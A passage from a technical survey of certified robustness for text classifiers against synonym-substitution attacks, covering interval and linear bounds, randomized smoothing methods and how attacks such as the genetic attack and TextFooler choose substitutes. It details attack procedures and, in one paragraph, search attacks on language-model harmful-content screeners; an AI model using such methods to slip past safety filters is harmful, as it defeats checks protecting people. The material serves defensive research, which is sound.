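Bounding each neuron by two linear functions of the word vectors, instead of two constants, loses less information. In the subtraction example, both inputs are then the same function of the same word, so they cancel to 0. Only the curved or bent parts of the network need an approximation. For example, when an input v is between −1 and 1, ReLU(v) lies between 0 and 0.5v + 0.5.

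*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* describes software that derives such limits for almost any network. It can carry the linear functions forward from the words or work backward from the output. A hybrid that needs less computation uses intervals for the inner layers and works backward only from the output. The final limit on the score is a sum with one term per word, and the word-by-word recursion described earlier finds its extreme value for a given R without stretching the word vectors.

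The experiments used SST-2 and included transformers, the attention-based design behind today's large language models. "Linear" in this table means the forward and backward calculations combined, and "hybrid" means intervals followed by a backward calculation:

| Network and training | Limits used | Unaltered texts | Certified, R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
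| Transformer, ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| LSTM, ordinary | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, trained with intervals | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, trained with the hybrid | Hybrid | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

For the transformer with ordinary training, tighter bounds raise the certified result for a single swap from 0.6% to 65.0% without changing the network. They don't improve the LSTM's result. When training targets the certificate, the hybrid gains only 0.8 points over intervals, so the network appears to have adapted to the bounds used in training.

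The interval figures are identical at every R because the box does not depend on the budget. The hybrid method uses the budget, at least in its last step, but its figures are also flat. Training with R = 6 presumably made the network so insensitive to synonyms that allowing six swaps instead of one barely affected the results.

None of this scaled easily to BERT. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote that their IBP method still could not handle large pretrained transformers, because the bounds on attention layers were too loose.

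### Moving the synonyms closer together

One can start with smaller boxes instead of improving the bounds inside the network. Huang and colleagues did this by switching to counter-fitted vectors. The gain was largest for an ordinarily trained network at R = 1, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly.

Wang and colleagues train the word vectors for this purpose. They prove that the gap between the network's output and its bounds is at most a constant, set by the weights, times the largest gap between a word and its synonyms in each coordinate. Their loss for a word therefore includes the sum of these largest gaps over all coordinates, which pulls synonyms together. It also rewards distance from randomly chosen words, up to a cap.

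Without the second part, the vectors could collapse. Halving every vector would halve every box, but the network could undo the benefit by doubling its weights, so the size of a box matters relative to the distance to other words. Pulling synonyms together can also pull unrelated words towards each other through chains of synonym pairs. When Wang and colleagues set the cap close to zero, accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped sharply.

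They used the same type of product set as Jia and colleagues, with up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word and no budget, and a somewhat larger convolutional network. The new vectors raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. The baselines are their own retuned version of IBP. Their table lists the original at 67.83% on IMDB, so the larger network and better tuning added about as much as the new vectors. The gain from the vectors is still large and consistent across datasets, and the certificates are valid.

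The vectors helped even without certified training. After one pass of ordinary training on top of them, the network had 72.37% certified accuracy on IMDB, though further ordinary training reduced it. Wang and colleagues also tested hiding some of each word's synonyms during training and certifying against the full list. Plain IBP got worse quickly as they hid more, while ordinary training on the new vectors held up fairly well. This partly answers the complaint that certified defences need to know the attacker's list in advance, since training, at least, can do without some of it.

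### Limiting slopes instead of values

Bouri and Saoud take a different approach with what they call a growth bound matrix. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input j, anywhere in the allowed region. If a substitution moves the inputs by amounts δ_j, then output i changes by at most

Σ M_ij |δ_j|.

In the "good film" example both slopes are 1. The first word can move by up to 0.4 and the second by up to 0.1, so the score stays within 0.6 ± 0.5, or between 0.1 and 1.1. The upper limit is looser than the 0.9 obtained with intervals, because the formula uses the size of the largest move and ignores its direction.

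They derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4 (an earlier relative of Mamba), and add the sum of its entries to the training loss. Training this way is much faster than with IBP. An epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for IBP. It also didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, where the convolutional network got 90.2%, compared with 81.7% with IBP.

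The headline figure of 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is accuracy under one search attack, PSO. The same LSTM got 76.8% under another attack, PWWS. Neither figure comes from the matrix, which for the LSTM covers only a single step, from one word and the previous state to the next state. Certifying a review would require chaining the limits through every word and then through the final classification layer.

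The defence was much weaker on S4. Accuracy under three attacks was between 42.6% and 52.6%, which was still higher than the undefended network's.

In S-GBT, Bouri and colleagues add limits T_ijk on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their limit on the output is

Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j||δ_k|.

For a given network, the new formula is never tighter than the old one, because the first sum is already a valid bound and the second can only add to it. It could be tighter if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text instead of their maximum. The paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness, but with the formula as it stands, any benefit has to come from training the network to be smoother. The method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, but not ReLU, which has no curvature to penalise.

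The reported results look like a big step forward, with gains of up to 23.4 points over the growth bound matrix. Most of that seems to come from a change in how they count. The S-GBT figures, as noted earlier, leave out texts the network got wrong to begin with. The 2025 paper describes a random sample of test texts, and the new comparison repeats its figures unchanged. Multiplying the new figures by accuracy on unaltered texts puts the two on roughly the same footing:

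| Under the PWWS attack | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT over all texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 76.3% | 80.3% | 64% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58% |

If the 2025 figures cover all sampled texts, S-GBT performs about as well as the older method in one case and clearly worse in the other three. The 84.78% from Wang and colleagues is still the highest IBP result described here for certificates over a full product set on IMDB.

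## How randomized smoothing certifies the set

Randomized smoothing rewords a text at random thousands of times, labels each version with an ordinary classifier and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation proves that no permitted substitution can change the result. The calculation uses only the labels, not limits computed inside the network, so the method works on networks of any depth, including BERT, for which interval bounds are too loose. SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, adapts randomized smoothing from image classification to synonym substitution.

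The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is the whole procedure of rewording and voting, and not to the underlying network alone. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the procedure on every text. In SAFER's experiments, this took 5,000 classifications per review, compared with two passes for IBP.

### A vote over random rewordings

SAFER gives every word w a noise set N(w), which contains w itself. To make one random version of a sentence, it replaces each word independently with a word drawn uniformly from that word's noise set. The noise set, which the defender chooses, need not match the substitution set, which lists the words an attacker may use.

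Write p(x,c) for the probability that the network gives label c to a random version of sentence x. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest p. An attacker who changes some words also changes the noise sets at those positions, and so shifts the vote. The size of the shift depends on how much the old and new noise sets have in common. The overlap of a word is the shared fraction for its worst substitute:

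q(w) = min |N(w) ∩ N(w′)| / |N(w)|, over all substitutes w′ of w.

Sort the overlaps of the words in the sentence from smallest to largest, q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ …, and let

D = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where R is the count budget. Ye and colleagues prove that no sentence in the attacker's set can have a vote share more than D away from the original's, for any label. The winning label might lose D and the runner-up might gain D, so the text gets a certificate if

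p(x, winner) − p(x, runner-up) > 2D.

A small example shows why this holds. Suppose the noise set of "good" is "good", "great", "fine" and "nice", and that of "great" is "great", "good", "fine" and "superb". They share three words out of four, so the overlap is 0.75. Suppose "film" and "movie" also share three out of four, and no other permitted swap has a smaller overlap. Random rewording turns "good film" into one of 16 equally likely phrases, and does the same for "great movie". The two sets of 16 share 3 × 3 = 9 phrases, which the network labels the same way in both cases. At worst, it labels the other seven rewordings of "good film" positive and the other seven of "great movie" negative. The positive share then changes by 7/16, or 0.4375, which is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75.

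If both words can change, "positive" therefore needs more than 93.75% of the vote. If R = 1, D is 0.25 and "positive" needs more than 75%. The argument requires the noise sets of a word and its substitutes to be the same size, because otherwise a shared phrase would not have the same probability in both cases.

The bound is also the best possible from the vote shares alone. Ye and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same shares on the original text and loses the full D on an altered one. A real network is unlikely to behave this badly, but ruling it out would take information from inside the network, which smoothing does not use.

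Even when overlaps are close to 1, D can be large if many words can change. If every word has an overlap of 0.99 and R = 10, D is 1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096, and the margin has to exceed 0.19. With two labels, the winning label needs about 60% of the vote. If R = 100, D is 0.634 and the required margin is 1.27. A margin cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. The largest budget at which certification is possible is R = 68.

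The method accounts for independent substitutions by multiplying the shared part by the overlap at each changed position. The attacker may choose the worst swap at each position regardless of the others, and a random version of the text counts as shared only if its words at all the changed positions lie in both noise sets.

### Estimating the vote

With 100 noise words at each of 200 positions, a review has 10^400 random versions, so nobody can count the vote exactly. SAFER draws n versions and measures the shares in that sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, then gives

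true margin ≥ measured margin − 2 √( (ln(1/δ) + ln m) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of labels. Ye and colleagues use n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, which for two labels means subtracting 0.046. In the example with overlap 0.99 and R = 10, the measured margin must therefore exceed 0.24 instead of 0.19. Halving the allowance would take four times as many samples.

The 1% is the risk that an unlucky sample of the original text makes the margin look bigger than it is, not the chance that any given attack succeeds. If the true margin exceeds 2D, the exact vote is the same for every sentence in the set. In use, however, the program also has to estimate the vote on the text it receives, and that estimate may pick the wrong label when an attack has brought the shares close to a tie.

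Ye and colleagues trained the network on randomly reworded texts. For BERT, they trained only the top layer. They tested on 1,250 IMDB reviews and allowed every word to change. A convolutional network reached 81.16% certified accuracy, against 79.74% for their own run of the IBP method of Jia and colleagues. BERT reached 87.35%. Without the defence, a search attack had cut BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews with five labels, certified accuracy fell to 24.92% for the convolutional network and 14.00% for IBP.

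### Synonym chains inside the noise sets

Ye and colleagues build a word's noise set from its synonym-connected class, which contains every word that a path of synonym pairs links to the original. If the class has no more than K words, all of them form the noise set. Otherwise, the noise set is the K members closest to the word by the cosine similarity of their GloVe vectors. A word and its synonym always belong to the same class, so their noise sets have the same size. The substitution sets themselves would make poor noise sets because "film" might have six synonyms and "movie" nine, which breaks the requirement of equal size, and the two lists might share few words.

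The attacker may move each word only one synonym step from the original, while the noise may move it many steps. Suppose the list pairs "film" with "picture" and "picture" with "image", but not "film" with "image". The certificate for "a dull film" does not have to cover "a dull image". The random versions can still include that phrase, and the network's predictions on it count toward the vote that determines the certificate.

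Random versions whose meaning has drifted do not make the proof unsound. They are used only to produce a vote, and their meaning can drift any distance as long as the vote still favours the right label. Drift does lower accuracy, because the network has to classify a review from versions that may no longer mean the same thing.

The drawback is clearest when the noise set is a whole class. Every member then has the same noise set, the overlap is exactly 1, and changing the word adds nothing to D. But the vote shares are also identical whichever member appears in the text, so the smoothed classifier gives the same output for "film" and "image". This protects it against swaps several steps away, which it did not need to resist. If a chain joins a word of praise to a lukewarm one, the classifier also treats those two words as the same.

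Large classes need the cap, which again allows overlaps below 1. With K = 100, overlaps in these classes are multiples of 0.01, so the largest value below 1 is 0.99. By the earlier calculation, when every word may change, a certified review can contain at most 68 words with an overlap below 1 (64 after the allowance for sampling). In a certified review of 200 words, at least 132 must therefore have an overlap of 1, usually because they have no synonyms or their whole class fits into the noise set.

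SAFER's results for different values of K on IMDB, with the convolutional network, show the trade-off. The last column gives the largest number of imperfectly overlapping words that any certificate could tolerate, calculated from the formula for D without the sampling allowance:

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Gap (points) | Most words with overlap below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
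| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 | 13 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 | 34 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 | 68 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 | 172 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 | 692 |

Raising the number of noise words from 20 to 100 increases certified accuracy by almost 16 points and lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than half a point. At 1,000, almost all of the classifier's correct predictions are certified, but it misclassifies a third of the reviews. The drop between 250 and 1,000 shows that some classes contain more than 250 words, since otherwise the two settings would have produced the same noise sets.

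Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, object that SAFER's noise connects many unrelated words and so makes it harder for the network to tell texts apart. When they increased the noise in their experiments, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%. The table above supports the objection for large K, but not for K = 100, where the loss is negligible. The effect depends heavily on the synonym list, because a list with more pairs can form longer chains. Zhao and colleagues used the lists of Jia and colleagues and describe them as more complicated than SAFER's.

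### Treating synonyms as one shared list

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) avoids overlapping lists by assuming that synonyms all share the same list. Under this assumption, if "film" and "picture" are synonyms and "picture" and "image" are synonyms, then "film" and "image" must be synonyms too. Lists built from a similarity threshold do not have this property, so the assumption in effect merges each group of words linked by synonymy into a single substitution set.

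Their method, WordDP, borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing whether any one person's record is in it. Here the sentence corresponds to the database and each word to a record. The program draws random rewordings from the attacker's own set, gives more weight to those that the network scores like the original, and averages the scores. The weights ensure that moving from one sentence in the set to another changes each label's average by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a setting. The label cannot change if

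average score of the winner > e^(2ε) × average score of the runner-up.

For ε = 0.5, the winning class needs 2.72 times the runner-up's score, or 73% against 27%. For ε = 1.5, it needs 20 times as much, and hardly any IMDB text was certified at that setting. A smaller ε makes certificates easier to get but spreads the weight more evenly over the rewordings, so the original wording has less influence on the classifier's prediction. Certifying one IMDB review took 6.25 seconds with this method, compared with 230 for SAFER.

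The proof requires the original and the altered text to draw their rewordings from the same pool. Shared lists ensure this when every word may change. With a smaller budget of R swaps, the sentences within R swaps of the altered text differ from those within R swaps of the original. The proof assumes they are the same, so certificates for smaller budgets look doubtful.

Wang and colleagues' attack on AG News texts that had a WordDP certificate adds to the doubt. Even at the best setting, only 71.9% of the texts kept the right label, although accuracy on unaltered texts was close to 100%. The attack takes synonyms from WordNet and also swaps names, so many of its sentences may use words outside the certified lists. Without a count of these sentences, the figure cannot confirm that the certificates hold.

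### Adding noise to vectors instead of words

CISS, the alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose, adds noise after the text has become a list of numbers, so it needs no noise sets and no chains. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector s. The program adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ, and a deep network built on BERT labels the result. The certificate compares two distances. IBP, applied only to the encoder, limits how far any permitted substitution can move the vector:

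shift = √( Σ max(upperⱼ − sⱼ, sⱼ − lowerⱼ)² ), summed over the coordinates j.

The vote gives a safe distance, within which the label cannot change:

safe distance = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the safe distance is 1.28. The text gets a certificate if the shift is no larger than that.

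This split makes sense because IBP only has to handle the encoder's few layers. Training penalises the encoder whenever the shift comes too close to the safe distance, which pushes it to give synonyms similar encodings. The encoder also adjusts to the amount of noise, so raising σ from 0.5 to 4 never changed certified accuracy on Yelp by more than 0.4 points. CISS still needs the attacker's lists, because IBP builds its boxes from them.

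Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, also work with word vectors but draw the noise from synonyms. They criticise SAFER's uniform noise because it replaces "good" with "admirable" as often as with the closer synonym "excellent". They use a staircase-shaped distribution instead, in which a word's synonyms are ranked by similarity and the probability of drawing one falls by a factor of e^ε with each step down the ranking. They set ε to 5/s, where s is the number of words in the noise set.

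The certificate limits the sum of the ranks. Replacing a word with its nearest synonym uses up 1, and replacing it with its tenth-nearest uses up 10. The total that a vote can certify is the larger of

ln(p_A/p_B) / 2ε and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

With s = 50, ε is 0.1, and a vote of 95% to 5% certifies a total of 23. That covers 23 swaps to the nearest synonym, or a single swap to the 23rd-nearest. This set differs from a product set with a count budget because a close synonym uses less of the total than a distant one. To cover a full product set, the total must be large enough to allow the most distant synonym at every position at once. That total is 200 for a text of 50 words with four synonyms each.

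This is not possible for long texts at low noise. Zhang and colleagues draw 100,000 samples and ask for 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous sample with s = 50 certifies a total of only about 89. Their IMDB reviews average 215 words, so the 89.6% certified accuracy they report at this noise level cannot mean that every word of an average review may change, unless most of the words have no synonyms. With s = 250 the maximum total rises to about 444, but certified accuracy falls to 78.8%. Text-CRS also certifies against reordering, inserting and deleting words, with a different type of noise for each.

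### Why the percentages do not compare

Three papers report certified accuracy for SAFER on IMDB with BERT, and their figures range from 69.20% to 87.35%:

| Who ran the test | Word lists or noise level | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GloVe similarity of at least 0.8 | 87.35% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Lists of Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter | 69.20% | 76.45% | – |
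| Zhang and colleagues | GloVe similarity, low noise (s = 50) | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GloVe similarity, high noise (s = 250) | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

SAFER scores 18 points lower in the second row than in the first. The confidence level also differs (99% and 99.9%), and the training may too, but the different substitution lists are the obvious reason. A larger substitution set gives the attacker more choice and lowers the overlaps, which can only make a certificate harder to get. The ranking of the methods also changes between papers. CISS beats SAFER by seven points in its own paper but loses to it at low noise in *Text-CRS*. *Text-CRS* states that its method is more accurate than CISS in every setting, but its own results put CISS five points ahead on IMDB at high noise.

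The same caution applies to comparisons with IBP, since two methods can be ranked only by results for the same lists and the same budget. SAFER's 87.35% and the 84.78% that IBP reached with specially trained word vectors are for different lists. On the lists used for the IBP figure, which come from Jia and colleagues, SAFER got 69.20%.

### Hiding words at random

RanMASK needs no synonym lists. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, designed it that way because attackers do not publish the lists they use. Some attacks try up to 50 synonyms per word, some generate substitutes with BERT, and some misspell words. RanMASK replaces a random selection of the words with a blank symbol, has the network label the remaining text, repeats this, and takes a vote over the labels. BERT and similar models suit this task because they learned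 to fill in such blanks during pretraining.

If the changed words all happen to be hidden, the masked copies of the original and the altered text are identical and so are the votes. Only copies that show at least one changed word can differ. For a text of L words of which k stay visible, the share of such copies is

D = 1 − C(L−R, k) / C(L, k).

When two words of a 20-word text are visible, D is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.28 for three, 0.37 for four and 0.45 for five. With two labels, a 95% vote is just enough to certify five changes, whatever the new words are. Hiding each word independently with probability b would give D = 1 − b^R, where b^R is a product over positions, like SAFER's.

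Hiding more words makes the certificate stronger but classification harder. On AG News, Zeng and colleagues could hide 90% of the words and still get 91.1% accuracy on unaltered texts, since a few words often reveal the topic. On SST-2, accuracy dropped from 92.4% with 20% hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and at 90% the classifier was no better than guessing. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word such as "love", which is missing from most copies when 90% of the words are hidden.

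They report certifying more than half of the texts against any change of up to five words on AG News and two on SST-2. There are two reasons to think these figures are too high.

The certificate multiplies D by a factor β, the probability that the network still gives the winning label when at least one changed word is visible in the copy. The formula is correct if β is calculated for the positions the attacker actually picks. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random positions, find it close to the winner's overall vote share, and use that share instead. But an attacker does not pick positions at random. In the 20-word example with a vote of 80%, their rule certifies four changes, because 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.37 is just above 0.5. If all the dissenting votes come from copies that hide the four words, however, only 43% of the copies are sure to keep the winning label, and the attack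 can succeed. Without β, the rule certifies three changes. *CluCERT* scales the same D by a factor of its own.

The other problem is a counting error. If 60% of the words stay visible, changing one word can affect 60% of the copies, and even with the estimated β no vote is strong enough for a certificate. Yet the results give a median of one certified word at this setting on both datasets, and on SST-2 even when 80% of the words stay visible. The printed procedure explains this, because it adds one to the number of words after every successful test and returns the first number that fails. If the experiments used the procedure as printed, the correct medians are four words and one word.

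This may also explain a result in *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), which tested RanMASK on three mixture-of-experts models. These large language models send each word through only a few of their many sub-networks. On SST-2, standard attacks broke between 33% and 39% of the certificates while staying within the certified number of changes. *CertMoE* attributes this to the routing, since a changed word can activate different sub-networks, so the certificate no longer describes one fixed function.

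That is hard to accept, because the smoothing proof makes no assumption about what happens inside the network and requires only that the same masked text always gets the same label. The masking rate is a more likely cause. The experiments masked 20% of the words, so a single changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, and D alone would rule out every certificate. The broken certificates must have come from an estimated factor or a counting error, and a sound version of the method would not have issued them.

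The remedy in *CertMoE* first certifies that an altered text can activate only sub-networks from a limited pool, then certifies the model restricted to that pool. Attacks broke at most 9% of the resulting RanMASK certificates on SST-2. However, the method certified only 38% to 64% of the texts, compared with 89% to 94% before, and it still estimates its factors from samples.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for random masking and random replacement without such a factor. It considers all classifiers with the observed vote on the original text and finds the one that would do worst on the altered text. Each noisy text has one probability if the input is the original and another if it is the altered version. The worst classifier gives its correct votes to noisy texts that are common under the original and rare under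 the altered input. Finding the best selection is a knapsack problem, like choosing what to pack in a bag with limited room. For SAFER's noise, the same reasoning recovers D.

Chen and colleagues applied this to language models that screen requests for harmful content. When the program replaced tokens (words or pieces of words) at random with others from the whole vocabulary, GPT-4o was certified to keep flagging a harmful request after any change of up to 2.02 tokens on average. The certificates are small, but testing with attacks alone would have been misleading. Under most of the randomised defences they tried, more than 60% of prompts appeared safe against a strong search attack, and they attributed much of that to the randomness interfering with the search.

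*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) points out that when smoothing masks tokens or replaces them with tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the bound depends on how many tokens change, not which ones.

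## Substitutes fixed by the original sentence and substitutes chosen step by step

Most of the certificates described so far cover sets in which the original sentence determines all the allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues adopted that rule in response to the genetic attack, which chooses each substitute based on a text it has already altered. The same synonym lists can lead to different sentences under the two rules.

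### How the genetic attack builds on its own changes

Alzantot and colleagues built the attack around a routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text. The text can be the original review or a version that earlier calls have altered. Each call has four steps:

1. Pick a position at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Look up the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours of the word now at that position, and drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
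3. Rank the remaining candidates by their language-model scores in the current surroundings, and keep the best four.
4. Insert the candidate that most raises the score of the wrong label.

The search begins with 60 altered copies of the review, each produced by one call to Perturb. In every round it keeps the most successful copy and makes 59 new ones. Each new copy takes every word at random from one of two parent copies, usually ones that already score well, and then goes through Perturb once. The search stops when the label flips, or after 20 rounds. Calling Perturb repeatedly without recombining copies flipped only 52% of the IMDB predictions, compared with 97% for the full attack.

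Steps 2 and 3 both use the current text, and the published procedure does not prevent step 1 from picking the same position again. After changing "film" to "picture", the attack can return to that position and insert "image", even if "image" is not on the list for "film". In 20 rounds, it could in principle replace the word at one position 20 times.

The attack is likely to pick some words more than once. If it is equally likely to pick any of 40 words, ten picks have a 71% chance of including a repeat, ignoring recombination. The attack can change at most 20% of the words in a review, but a word replaced three times presumably counts as one changed word.

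### Why Jia and colleagues fixed the lists in advance

Jia and colleagues object that chained substitution gives a "hard-to-define attack surface", because changing one word can allow or rule out changes to others. For example, if a filter rejects ungrammatical text, "the actors were good" can become "the cast was good" only if "actors" changes first, because the filter would reject "the actors was good". Checking whether a sentence with ten changed words is reachable might require trying all 3,628,800 orders. A chain can also change a word temporarily to get another substitute past the filter, then change it back.

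This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one sentence that flips the label, but a certificate must cover every sentence in the set. The set therefore needs a description that a proof can use. With fixed lists, checking whether a sentence belongs to the set only requires looking up one word per position.

Using the current text is also slow. A full run of 20 rounds makes 1,240 calls to Perturb, which can require 9,920 language-model scores with eight candidates per call. Fixed lists for a 100-word review need at most 800 scores, and a program can compute them before the search starts.

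Jia and colleagues' remaining objection is that the attack can replace the same word many times, "leading to semantic drift" at a single position. They don't measure how often this happened or how much it changed the meaning, so their objection rests on what the procedure permits.

Their remedy is to compute S(x,i), including the language-model filter, from the original sentence x and to forbid repeated substitutions.

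Once the lists are fixed, the ban on repeats no longer affects which sentences are reachable. Changing "film" to "movie" and then to "picture" gives the same result as going straight to "picture", provided both words come from the list for "film". OpenAttack, a software library of text attacks, has a version of the genetic attack that fixes its lists by looking up the original words' neighbours once, before the search. It avoids positions it has already changed until no others are left. If it then changes a position again, the new word still comes from the original word's list. This version has no language-model filter, so it never leaves the product set, unlike the attack it is named after.

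### Comparing the two sets

Let T(y,i) be the words that may stand at position i when the current text is y. One step changes one position of y to a word in T(y,i). The chained set is

C_R(x) = { all texts reachable from x in at most R steps }.

The anchored set is B_R(x), the product set with a count budget defined earlier, with every list S(x,i) fixed by the original sentence.

Suppose the lists ignore context, so that each word w has the same list N(w) wherever it appears. Then S(x,i) = N(xᵢ) and T(y,i) = N(yᵢ). In this case, B_R(x) is exactly the set of texts that chains of at most R steps can reach without changing any position twice. The proof has two halves:

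- Take any sentence in B_R(x) and make its changes one at a time, in any order. Each position still holds its original word when its turn comes, so the new word is on the current list, N(xᵢ). The chain has at most R steps and no repeats.
- Take any chain of at most R steps with no repeats. Each step replaces an original word with a word from N(xᵢ), and no later step touches that position. The final text therefore differs from x at no more than R positions and has a word from S(x,i) at each of them, so it belongs to B_R(x).

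With lists of this kind, anchoring removes only the sentences that require changing the same position more than once. In the earlier example of 20 words with four substitutes each, the anchored set has 76,081 sentences at R = 3. If the lists are symmetric and otherwise overlap as little as possible, each word has four synonyms, 12 words two steps away and 36 words three steps away, and the chained set has 95,281 sentences. Anchoring removes 19,200 of them, about a fifth. Both sets contain all 72,960 sentences in which three words are each replaced by one of their four synonyms.

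If there is a context filter, anchoring also changes the text that the filter scores, so neither the anchored set nor the chained set necessarily contains the other. Chained substitution can produce "the cast was good", but an anchored filter tests "was" next to the original word "actors" and may reject it. The anchored filter accepted "terrifying buddy", but a filter applied to the current text would have scored the two words together and might have rejected the phrase. Anchoring makes the set easy to describe, but it removes this check on how substitutes fit together.

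Recombination weakens the language-model check in the original attack too, because a recombined text can contain neighbouring words from different parents that the model never scored together. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out that the original implementation does not test recombined texts against the attack's constraints. Their implementation does, and if a text fails, it tries again up to 20 times and then uses one of the parents.

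Anchoring only removes repeated changes and dependence on altered context. It does not remove bad synonyms from the original word's list, and the attacker may still combine them with substitutes at other positions, up to the budget.

### How far repeated steps can turn a word vector

Suppose a list contains the words whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8, the threshold Ye and colleagues use. The angle between the two vectors is then at most 36.9°. Two steps can add up to 73.7°, which has a cosine of 0.28, and three steps to 110.6°, which has a cosine of −0.35. The vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.352, 0.936) form such a chain, with a cosine of 0.8 between each vector and the next, but the last points partly away from the first.

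These are worst cases. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the full range for two steps. If z is the word in the middle, then

|sim(x,y) − sim(x,z) × sim(z,y)| ≤ √( (1 − sim(x,z)²)(1 − sim(z,y)²) ).

If two successive substitutions each have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the similarity between the original word and the final one lies within 0.64 ± 0.36, or between 0.28 and 1. It is 1 if the second substitution undoes the first, and 0.64 if the second moves in an unrelated direction.

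Other attacks use different thresholds, sometimes in different units. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that for vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ. The genetic attack's distance limit of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The paper gives 0.75, which would be correct if 0.5 were a limit on the squared distance. It also examines TextFooler, a 2019 attack that replaces the most important words first and accepts cosines as low as 0.5.

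| Lowest cosine for one step | Used by | Largest angle | Lowest cosine after two steps | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yoo and colleagues | 25.8° | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.875 | Genetic attack, limit on distance | 29.0° | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | Ye and colleagues | 36.9° | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| 0.75 | Genetic attack, limit on squared distance | 41.4° | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | TextFooler | 60.0° | −0.50 | −1.00 |

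Counter-fitting is designed to give the vectors of opposites a cosine similarity of 0 or below. Where it succeeds, two substitutions at a threshold of 0.8 cannot turn a word into its opposite, but three might. At TextFooler's lower threshold, two could be enough. If the substitute lists are fixed by the original sentence, each word stays within one step of the original however long the search runs.

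### Anchoring words, context and whole texts separately

An attack can compare the new word with the old one, test how the new word fits its surroundings, and measure the similarity of the whole text. Each check may use either the original or the latest version as its reference.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable parts. Every constraint in the library has a setting called compare_against_original. According to TextAttack's documentation, "true" makes the original text the reference, and "false" makes it the most recent text from which the program produced the candidate. The 2020 recipes for four attacks use these references:

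| Recipe | Word vectors | Context or grammar | Whole-text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Original | Original (part of speech) | Latest text |
| BAE | No check | Original (part of speech) | Original |
| Genetic attack | Latest text | Latest text (language model) | No check |
| Genetic attack, Jia and colleagues' version | Original | Original (language model) | No check |

All four also forbid changing a word twice, so TextAttack's recipe for the genetic attack cannot produce the repeated substitutions that Jia and colleagues objected to. The recipe's word-vector setting has no effect, because at any position the attack may still change, the latest word is the original word. Only the language-model filter still depends on the altered text.

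TextFooler has the opposite arrangement, with anchored word substitutes and a whole-text check that can drift. The check uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into a single vector. TextAttack's recipe allows the vectors before and after each change to differ by up to 0.5 radians, or 28.6°, so three changes could add up to 86° without failing any single comparison. The encoder reads only a 15-word window around the changed word, so differences add up this way only when the changes are close together. The recipe skips the check for texts shorter than the window.

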